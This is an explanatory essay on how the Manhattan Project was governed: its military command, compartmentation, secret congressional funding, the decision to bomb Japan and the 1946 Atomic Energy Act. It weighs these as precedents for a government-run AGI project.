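# The Manhattan Project as a model for governing a national AGI project

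## What was the Manhattan Project, and what would a national AGI project be?

The Manhattan Project was the secret program in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its name comes from the Manhattan Engineer District, which the Army Corps of Engineers set up in August 1942 with an office in New York. The project ended on January 1, 1947, when a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over its plants and laboratories.

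Since 2024, American officials and commentators have often cited the Manhattan Project as a model for advanced AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. Her examples include the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who invoke the project can mean very different things, such as a large budget, a deadline or an Army general in charge.

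### The bomb project

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. Within a year, scientists who had fled Europe were warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might use it to build a weapon. Federal support began small, but by mid-1942 the work needed tight security and factories as well as laboratories. It went to the Army Corps of Engineers for both reasons, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010). Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command that September, and Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on December 28.

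A bomb required either uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which reactors make from the common form of uranium. Nobody knew which material would be ready first, so Groves built plants for both. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a shorter official account, describes three main sites. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235. Hanford, Washington, made plutonium in three reactors on the Columbia River. Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed and built the bombs. The project tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on August 9. Gosling puts the dead at 140,000 in Hiroshima by the end of 1945 and 70,000 in Nagasaki by January 1946.

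By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, far more than planned. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for Congress, cites an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Compared with the rest of the war, the bomb was not especially expensive. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average of $5 billion in 1996 dollars for each of four devices, or about $20 billion altogether, against $64 billion for tanks. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, a labor force that Gosling compares to the American automobile industry's. Because workers came and went, the total number who worked on the bomb was higher.

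In Gosling's view, the project stood out because it put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes, entirely in secret. Groves froze factory designs before the research behind them was finished. He also skipped pilot plants, the small trial factories that manufacturers normally build first. Some of this haste caused delays. In December 1943, for example, he had to shut down the first large electromagnetic separator at Oak Ridge because its magnet coils had shorted out.

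### How the government ran it

Three features of wartime governance matter for the comparison with AI: military direction, compartmented secrecy and presidential command.

Research scientists dominated the bomb effort until 1942. After the transfer, an Army officer held overall command, and Gosling describes the scientists as playing a supporting role in a construction enterprise. Groves originally planned to go further and make Los Alamos a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*.

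Compartmentation means giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. According to the Nuclear Museum, project employees could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Many employees learned what they had been working on from radio reports of Hiroshima. Los Alamos was a partial exception because Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists needed weekly colloquia to solve hard problems, but this openness did not extend outside the laboratory.

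Roosevelt approved the program's main steps and headed its chain of command, and Groves could count on money as long as the White House backed him. The present-day counterpart is sole authority, the president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. Gibbons compares this to AI, where the heads of a few companies decide more or less alone whether to release models that could eventually do great harm. A government project might only move that decision from a chief executive to a president.

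### AGI and the companies trying to build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. The distinction matters for governance because a project that reaches AGI could go on to build superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025) expect the most worrisome problems to come as systems grow well past human ability. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk.

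A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Barnett and Scher named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies explicitly aiming to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks, and as of December 2026 these three build the strongest publicly available models. No government owns any of them. A national AGI project would therefore start from a very different position than the Manhattan Project did in 1942, when no company was selling atomic bombs and the Army had no incumbent to buy out, merge or overrule.

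Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Developers train a model by adjusting those numbers on many thousands of specialized chips, which is slow and very expensive, but anyone who copies the finished file has the model. A thief then needs only enough computers to run it, whereas a spy who stole the plans for Oak Ridge would still have had to build the facility. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites work by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, suggesting that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights without government help. This is one of the more practical arguments for state involvement, and it applies even if the labs are otherwise well run.

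### From research grants to state ownership

A national AGI project is a program to build AGI that a government directs, funds or controls, whatever its legal form. The term is deliberately wide, since a government can take control, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, to various extents and by various mechanisms. Six forms cover most of the range, from the weakest control to the strongest:

| Form | Precedent | What it could look like in AI |
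|---|---|---|
| Research funding | A federal committee's $400,000 for the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence in December 1941 | The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI-for-science program |
| Priority ratings | The higher rating for project materials that Groves secured in September 1942 | An order for AI chips that suppliers must fill first |
| Defense contracts | DuPont's work on the plutonium plants | Military purchases of frontier models |
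| A consortium of labs | Sematech, which American chipmakers founded in 1987 with Defense Department support | Frontier labs that pool chips and staff under a federal agreement |
| One merged project | The Manhattan Project | A single program that alone trains the most capable models |
| State ownership | The AEC's monopoly on atomic research and development | Nationalized AI companies |

The boundaries between these forms are not firm. Priority ratings rest on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first. Suppliers must fill orders with the highest rating, DX, before all others. A rating by itself only changes who waits for chips. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the same law lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. An administration that used both powers fully might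 leave nobody outside its own program with enough computing power to train a frontier model. The result would be a centralized project, in which only one project in a country or alliance trains the most capable models, even though the labs would still have their shareholders. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

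The law has already come up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a frontier lab. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explained the law in February 2026, after the Pentagon had given Anthropic an ultimatum. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly voiced ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. The Pentagon also blacklisted the company from military contracts, and a federal appeals court let the blacklisting stand that September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Refusing to buy from a lab puts less pressure on it than compulsion does, because a lab with enough commercial customers can tolerate the lost revenue.

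Plans also differ in how much of the AI companies the government would own. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Adam Thierer argues against all such plans, separates "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, from "soft" nationalization through equity stakes or profit sharing. Proposals from 2026 range from a small stake to a full takeover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds a 5% stake, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...* A bill that the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* would give the public 50% of the largest companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman,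 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take them over.

A government can hold shares in a company without running it. Fortune (2026) described preliminary talks between senior officials and AI executives about companies voluntarily handing over stock, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for American households. Such a deal could make the public richer while leaving the labs' managers in charge. Sanders has written that his bill would also let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans.

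The bomb project put private companies under public command. DuPont and Tennessee Eastman remained private firms throughout the war, but Groves set the schedule, and in January 1943 he stunned the Oak Ridge contractors by demanding a working separator by July 1. The legal form of a national AGI project would therefore reveal little about who controlled it. It would be more useful to know who could give its staff orders and who could countermand them.

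### Effort and chain of command

Many calls for "a new Manhattan Project" concern only the scale of the effort. Stine puts the wartime project's cost at $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years. In its peak year, it accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. The same share of GDP in an economy of about $30 trillion would be roughly $120 billion a year. Congress could appropriate that much for AI without putting a general in charge or restricting communication among researchers.

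Copying the Manhattan Project's chain of command is a separate proposal and need not be expensive. A president could place a fairly small program under military direction and strict compartmentation. In terms of accountability, that program would resemble the original far more closely than a huge public research fund would.

Stine, writing about energy research, identified two conditions besides money behind the wartime success: officials could translate the threat into a concrete goal, and the government itself was the customer for the result. AI meets these conditions only in part. AGI is a level of ability, and no single test would prove it had been reached in the way that the desert explosion of July 1945 proved the bomb worked. Frontier labs also sell to businesses and the public. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to the public release of a general-purpose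 capability that users can keep improving.

Still, effort and structure may be hard to separate. Gosling calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. If that is right, the project was fast partly because nobody was in a position to object, and a supervised project with the same budget would be slower. The Apollo moon program is a reason not to read too much into this. By Stine's figures, it reached the same peak share of the economy as the Manhattan Project and a larger share of federal spending, 2.2%, and a civilian agency ran it in public. However, Apollo was spread over fourteen fiscal years.

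## Who ran the wartime bomb project, and who was kept from knowing?

Civilians led by Vannevar Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution, ran the American bomb effort until the middle of 1942. In June 1940 Bush persuaded Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee to organize science for the war. Their meeting lasted under ten minutes, according to Gosling's Department of Energy history. The committee absorbed the small uranium program, removed its military members and ended its dependence on military funds. Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee, which excluded refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard, who had pressed the government to act. He blocked further publication on uranium as well, so secrecy began well before the Army arrived. A year later Roosevelt put Bush in charge of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research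 and Development, and from then on Bush reported directly to the president.

### The chain of command

On October 9, 1941, Bush told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace about a British finding that a uranium bomb was feasible. Roosevelt instructed him to find out whether the United States could build one and at what cost, and to come back before starting production. He also confined policy questions to a Top Policy Group made up of Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush, and James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy. Congress, the State Department and the Navy were not represented. In Bush's account, retold by the historian Alex Wellerstein on his blog Restricted Data, Roosevelt gave a strange smile and answered "No, I guess not, not now" when Bush asked whether the secretary of the Navy should join the discussions.

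Roosevelt kept control of foreign relations. Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which the government published in August 1945, that by December 1941 Bush's part in them was limited to technical liaison. Roosevelt also wrote very little down. He returned Bush's report of November 1941 with a note approving it and advising Bush to keep it in his own safe. Wellerstein adds that Bush would often get Roosevelt to approve an idea and then present it to others as the president's, since they could not argue with Roosevelt as they might with Bush. In these years, Roosevelt's command of the project could therefore mean little more than approving what Bush had chosen to do.

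Bush arranged the transfer to the Army. The Corps of Engineers took about 60 percent of the proposed 1943 budget, or $54 million, for engineering, materials and sites, and Bush's office kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. For a few months nobody had the job of settling disputes between the Army and Bush's office. The first Army officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee while the scientists pressed him to buy it at once.

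The Army replaced him with Groves in September 1942, apparently without telling Bush. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the successor to one of the Oak Ridge plants, Groves visited Bush unexpectedly as the man in charge, and Bush went to senior Army officials for reassurance. On September 23 a meeting in Stimson's office created the Military Policy Committee to supervise Groves. The committee's report, now in the National Security Archive, lists its members as Bush (with Conant as his alternate), Rear Admiral William Purnell, Major General Wilhelm Styer and Groves, "with General Groves in executive charge". The committee had general charge of developing and making the bombs and planning their use.

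This board may not have restrained Groves much. On November 12, 1942, it followed his and Conant's recommendation to cancel the centrifuge, one of the four methods of producing bomb material, and take the other three straight to full scale. The scientists' executive committee ratified those decisions two days later. Groves then drafted the report that Bush sent to Roosevelt to win approval for full-scale construction. The board discussed targets as early as May 1943. According to minutes that Groves signed, the general view was that the first bomb should be dropped on a Japanese fleet in the harbor at Truk, in the Pacific. If it failed to explode, deep water would make it harder to salvage, and the members thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a dud.

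The contractors worked under Groves. DuPont was free to refuse, and its managers told Groves that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible at best and probably would not happen. The B Reactor Museum Association, which preserves the history of Hanford's first reactor, describes the company as extremely reluctant to take on such a speculative job. DuPont eventually agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The physicists in Chicago who had invented the reactor were disappointed to learn that a private firm would build and run the production plants.

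The University of California held the contract to operate Los Alamos and employed its civilian staff, but it did not control the laboratory. General Groves chose Oppenheimer as director and kept him there over the objections of security officers. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. The next month Groves, who enforced the project's security rules, ordered Oppenheimer cleared "irrespective of the information which you have". Groves later acknowledged that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

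### Compartmentation in practice

Bush's committees had already applied compartmentation to research. The Army extended it to nearly everything, including purchasing, as the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* recounts. Supervisors divided employees into small teams and forbade each team to inspect or discuss the others' work. The district broke up plant blueprints so that no one person could see what the whole plant was for. Manufacturers had to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

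The freer discussion at Los Alamos applied only inside the laboratory. In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, to settle what their scientists could tell each other. They agreed to exchange only information that would benefit the work at both places. They named the people who could exchange it and ruled out discussion of production reactors, military weapons and timetables. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Scientists who needed information that an agreement did not cover had to ask the district engineer or Groves.

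These rules protected information but also concentrated authority. A physicist at one site could rarely learn enough about the whole project to challenge a decision, and Groves chose the exceptions. Colonel John Lansdale's counterintelligence group, which worked from the Army's intelligence staff in the Pentagon, also answered to Groves in practice. When the War Department ordered such work moved to regional commands starting in January 1944, Groves brought the group into his own organization instead.

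Many scientists disliked the system. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that it meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Compton was milder, suggesting in December 1942 that the project increase the number of responsible people exempt from the restrictions. Szilard, who opposed the restrictions, told Congress after the war that the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier without them, but there is no good way to test his estimate.

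The secret also did not hold everywhere. Groves (1963) estimated that more than 600,000 people had passed through the project, not counting factory workers who made its equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the Army's own history. Investigators traced most of the leaks to carelessness or ignorance, but Soviet spies also got into the project.

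The press mostly kept quiet by agreement. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship, a civilian agency that ran a voluntary wartime code, sent editors and broadcasters a confidential request not to publish or broadcast anything about atomic energy, atom smashing, fission, or a list of elements that included uranium. The list also included elements of little importance to the bomb, so that uranium would not stand out. The arrangement sometimes failed, as in March 1944, when the *Cleveland Press* published a story about a forbidden city in New Mexico and named Oppenheimer as the man running it.

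Groves also prepared for the end of secrecy. According to the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, he brought in William Laurence, a science reporter at *The New York Times*, to watch the July 1945 test and learn how the project had developed the bomb. Laurence also drafted government press releases. Much of what Americans first read about the bomb therefore came from a journalist Groves had chosen.

### Money and Congress

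At first the War Department paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved under broader budget headings. The best short account is Patterson (1945), *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, a secret memo written that February. Patterson told Stimson that the funds had come from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and from an account called "Expediting Production", which he supervised as under secretary of war. Patterson and General Marshall had mentioned the project in general terms to a House appropriations subcommittee, in closed session and off the record.

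Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee on waste in the war program, asked the most persistent early questions. In June 1943 Stimson told him by telephone that the plant near Pasco, Washington, was part of a secret development, and Truman agreed to drop his inquiry. His committee later decided to visit the site anyway, but the War Department refused.

By 1944 the project needed a large appropriation of its own. In February Stimson, Marshall and Bush told House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin about the bomb. Senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges learned of it in June. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, covers the $800 million that followed, again under "expediting production". One of the senators was invited to the briefing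 by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to say where he was going, even to his own staff. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found no real discussion of its contents.

The historian Barton Bernstein responded harshly to her newspaper article on the subject. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) reprints passages in which he objects that she made errors and presented as a discovery what historians had mostly long known. The outline of the story does not depend on her, however. Only a handful of legislators knew that the money was for a bomb, but Patterson's memorandum shows that many knew a huge secret project was absorbing it. Patterson told a second House subcommittee in February 1945 that the project had spent $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several of its other questions, and the members raised no objection. Members of Congress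 had also heard about the project from their constituents.

Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who investigated military waste, came closest to forcing disclosure. In 1944 he insisted on an inspection, but Patterson talked him out of it. In February 1945 Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson and Groves went to see him and two colleagues. Patterson told the three that he did not know the nature of the project, but that Bush and others of the highest standing supported it. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would content him "for the time being". Stimson had two days to decide, because the House was about to debate the appropriation.

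Patterson also suggested letting a few trusted members visit the plants. Engel eventually saw Oak Ridge, after Roosevelt's death. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against believing everything Groves said.

Congress therefore kept its power over funding throughout the war, and the War Department took that power seriously enough to bargain with Engel. But Congress lacked the information to use it well. To block the funds, a member would have had to oppose a wartime project without knowing its purpose, even though the secretary of war called it essential to victory.

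### The vice president who knew

Vice President Wallace was included in the project, though popular accounts sometimes suggest that vice presidents were kept out of it. Bush briefed him in July 1941, and he attended the October meeting with Roosevelt, belonged to the Top Policy Group and convened the conference that approved the project's arrangements that December.

Truman replaced Wallace as vice president in January 1945, and Roosevelt told him nothing about the bomb before dying 82 days later, on April 12. Truman already knew a little about the project. In July 1943 he had written to a former Senate colleague that he understood the Pasco plant had to do with an explosive for a secret weapon. Stimson told him a little more on the evening he became president, and Stimson and Groves briefed him fully at the White House on April 25.

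Less senior people had known for much longer. George Elsey, a naval officer in the White House map room, later recalled that its staff had followed progress reports on the project for about three years. In September 1944, Bush noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter had gone to Roosevelt with worries about the project's postwar future, and that Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Access depended on the president and a few officials he trusted, and being next in line for the presidency was not enough to get it.

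### The decision to use the bomb

Britain was the only foreign government with a formal right to object to the bomb's use. In the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the bomb and never to use it against each other. Neither country would use it against anyone else or share its secrets without the other's consent. Wellerstein calls this "quite an amazing concession" by Roosevelt. The United States asked for consent in the summer of 1945, and Britain, which had strong reasons to want the war over, gave it readily on July 4. British officials had more doubts about publishing the Smyth Report. Congress passed the 1946 law on atomic energy without knowing about the agreement.

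Roosevelt and Churchill met again in September 1944 and initialed a note stating that, after "mature consideration", the bomb might perhaps be used against Japan. Bush, the project's founder, was not consulted about their talks. He complained in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944) that Roosevelt had negotiated on postwar relations with Britain without the advice of the Americans who had studied the matter.

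Truman inherited a program whose leaders expected to use the bomb. Two days before the April briefing, Groves (1945) wrote in a memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson that the bomb should be "a decisive factor in winning the present war more quickly". According to a Department of Energy history of international control, Stimson formed an Interim Committee of senior officials in early May to recommend how to use the bomb and to prepare a postwar policy. Stimson chaired it, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, represented Truman. On June 1 the committee, which could only advise, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, later changed his mind and asked that Japan be given a few days' warning.

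Scientists in Chicago tried to change the decision, though they ranked below the people making it. A group under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, sent Stimson's office a report dated June 11, arguing that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and start an arms race. They proposed a demonstration on a desert or barren island before observers from other countries. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, replied on June 16 that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, though they said they had no special competence in political and military questions.

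Szilard then collected 70 signatures, including his own, on a petition to the president dated July 17. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves, who held it until August 1. Stimson's office received it while Truman was still abroad, and Truman never saw it. Project scientists were divided, and many in Chicago favored some kind of military use. Truman might well have rejected the petition had he seen it, but secrecy kept the dissenters from appealing to Congress or the newspapers, so they could reach him only through Groves, whose plans they opposed.

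Groves also drafted the order to use the bomb. General Thomas Handy, acting chief of staff while Marshall was at the Potsdam conference in Germany, signed it on July 25 and addressed it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. It directed Spaatz's aircraft to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as weather allowed after about August 3, and to drop more as soon as the project had them ready. Stimson and Marshall approved the text. Truman knew of the plan and let it proceed, but he did not sign the order.

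Stimson (1945), in *Stimson July 30, 1945 Memorandum and Truman's Response*, asked Truman to approve a public statement about the bomb. Truman approved the statement's release in a handwritten note, which Elsey remembered as "Okay, release, but not before August two". The note is sometimes mistaken for the missing presidential order.

Civilian leaders overruled the soldiers on one important point, the bombing of Kyoto. Groves wanted the city on the target list, but Stimson removed it because of its cultural and religious importance. The State Department's *Use of atomic weapons in the war against Japan* lists the messages that Groves and Stimson's aide, George Harrison, sent to Stimson at Potsdam in July 1945. When the issue came up again there, Stimson still refused, and Truman supported him.

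The July 25 order already covered the attack on Nagasaki, so it needed no further decision in Washington. Officers on the Pacific island of Tinian moved the date from August 11 to August 9 because of the weather forecast. On August 10, as Japan offered to surrender on one condition, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready to drop after August 17 or 18. Marshall wrote on the report that nobody was to drop the bomb on Japan without express authority from the president. Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman had told the cabinet he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

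### Who could have said no

| Step | Who approved it | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Research, 1940–1941 | Bush, with Roosevelt's backing | Bush or Roosevelt |
| Transfer to the Army, 1942 | Roosevelt, at Bush's urging | Roosevelt; Bush, by declining to propose it |
| Full-scale plants, December 1942 | Roosevelt, on a report Groves had drafted | Roosevelt or the Military Policy Committee; DuPont could have delayed the plutonium plants |
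| The 1944 appropriation | Congress, mostly without knowing its purpose | The seven leaders who knew, or a majority willing to vote against an unexplained request |
| British consent, July 1945 | Churchill's government | Churchill |
| The order of July 25, 1945 | Stimson and Marshall | Truman, Stimson or Marshall |
| Nagasaki, August 9 | Officers on Tinian, under the July 25 order | The same three men, by issuing a new order in time |
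| A third bomb | Nobody | Truman, who did |

Individuals could also refuse to take part. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, and the work continued without him. Only a few officials could stop the whole project, and most of them had spent years trying to make it succeed. Truman had not, but he took office less than four months before Hiroshima, when the plants were already running and the planning was under way. Groves wrote in his 1962 memoir *Now It Can Be Told* that Truman's decision was essentially one of noninterference. The bombing would go ahead unless the president stepped in, which he did not do until August 10.

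## How did the bomb come under the president's command after the war?

When Truman halted the atomic bombing on August 10, 1945, he took charge of any further atomic attack on Japan. Congress decided in 1946 who would own the bombs, the plants and the knowledge in peacetime. It has never passed a law on who may order the bomb's use, so presidents have set those rules by directive.

### Two bills

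The War Department drafted the first bill for the Interim Committee. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945, and Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. The bill would have put atomic energy under nine part-time commissioners and a full-time administrator, and serving military officers could have held these posts. Gosling writes that Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings.

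Many of the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the bill. After years of compartmentation, they wanted to exchange information freely again. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who objected that the bill amounted to a judgment about how best to carry out research. Newspapers and magazines reported the scientists' views. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes them as political activists whom the public regarded with awe.

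The scientists presented the dispute as one between soldiers and civilians, which was only partly fair, since civilians could also run the commission proposed in the May-Johnson bill. Truman's budget office feared instead that part-time commissioners with long terms would escape the president's control. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on December 20 Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute that gave the program to a full-time civilian commission. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, Groves opposed the substitute as too weak on security. He also wanted the military to hold the weapons.

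Groves lost the argument over custody of the bomb but got much of the secrecy he wanted. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the Senate tightened the bill's rules on information. Senator Arthur Vandenberg also secured a formal role for the armed services. The Senate passed the bill on June 1 and the House on July 20, and Truman signed it on August 1.

### What the 1946 Act set up

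The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) five members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Nine civilians advised the commission on science. A Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives had a right to information on all military matters, including the use and storage of bombs. If it objected to an AEC action, the secretary of war or the secretary of the Navy could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final. The president also set the amount of bomb material to be made each year and had to approve weapons production at least once a year.

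The AEC owned all fissionable material in the United States, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could sustain a powerful chain reaction. It also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private owners of such material had to give it up and were compensated. Companies could still run the government's plants under contract, as DuPont had during the war, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission. Congress also wanted the Act to strengthen competition in private enterprise, but it put defense first.

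The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. The law applied even if no official had stamped a document, and the definition made no exception for someone who had worked out the information without government help, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress put nuclear secrecy into a statute, while other military secrets depended on executive rules that a president could rewrite. The penalties went up to death for disclosing secrets with intent to injure the United States.

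The secrecy rules barred the United States from sharing atomic information with Britain, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Congress loosened the rules slightly in Public Law 235 (1951), which let the AEC share certain Restricted Data with other nations. The president first had to make a formal determination, and the AEC had to inform the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

### The Joint Committee as a check

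The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each house. By its own account, it organized the day after Truman signed the Act but did not become fully operative until 1947. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and bills on atomic energy went to it. Most joint committees could only study and recommend, but this one could send bills to the floor of both houses. Later laws also gave it a say over the AEC's budget. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), the legal scholar Harold Green and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal called it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

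In 1944, only seven congressional leaders knew what they were funding. After the war, Congress had members with security clearances, a permanent staff and a legal right to information, which members sometimes used to restrain the program. In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons mounted on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. Their report helped persuade President John Kennedy to order electronic locks for such weapons in 1962.

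More often the committee pressed the AEC to do more. In 1949 its senior Republican senator, Bourke Hickenlooper, accused the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement", in a dispute largely about lax security. That autumn the AEC's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, a much larger weapon, and most of the commissioners agreed with them. McMahon, who had sponsored civilian control and by then chaired the committee, was one of the bomb's strongest advocates. He lobbied Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. Stanford Libraries' *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* also credits the committee with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy.

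The criticism that the committee advocated for atomic energy is therefore largely fair. Members of Congress who wanted atomic energy to succeed had reason to join, and their influence grew with the program. Stuart Symington, who had argued for giving the military the bombs when he was secretary of the Air Force, later sat on the committee as a senator. The committee held public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957, which gave the AEC's critics a platform. But secrecy left other members of Congress with little basis for questioning the committee's judgment.

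In 1974 Congress passed a bill requiring members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to report to their own houses every year. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not object but thought that public hearings and the information it already gave the committee were enough. Congress broke up the AEC soon afterward, partly because it had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977.

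Neither body had any say over using the bomb. The Act let the president order the AEC to give the military weapons for whatever purpose the president thought national defense required. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the reference site The President and the Bomb, which Wellerstein helps to write, points out that this clause concerns custody, meaning who physically holds the weapons. Even so, people often cite the clause as the legal basis of the president's launch authority.

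### From custody to command

In 1947 Truman assigned the whole stockpile to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, to the military's surprise. This gave him practical control over the bomb, because the military could not use weapons it did not hold. A national AGI project could copy this arrangement by having a civilian agency hold the model weights and release them to the military only on the president's order. The president would still be free to give that order.

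Officers assumed that someone senior would decide whether to use the bomb, but they were unsure who. In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg wrote that the decision would be made at a very high level, "probably by the President". In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked for a formal answer on who would decide and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might authorize use. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it.

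Britain had lost its veto by then. According to the notes to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, the two governments had reduced the wartime requirement of consent to one of consultation by early 1946. A new arrangement in January 1948 voided the Quebec Agreement. In December 1950 Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, only that he wished to keep him informed.

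The military made its main attempt to gain custody of the bombs on July 21, 1948, soon after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the White House meeting in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, mainly from Lilienthal's diary. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked for the entire stockpile. He argued that divided control risked confusion in a surprise attack and that troops needed to handle a weapon before using it. He also said the services could disperse the bombs for quick delivery, and that their experience would improve new designs. Lilienthal answered that only the AEC had the expertise to handle the bombs safely, and that the larger issue was civilian control.

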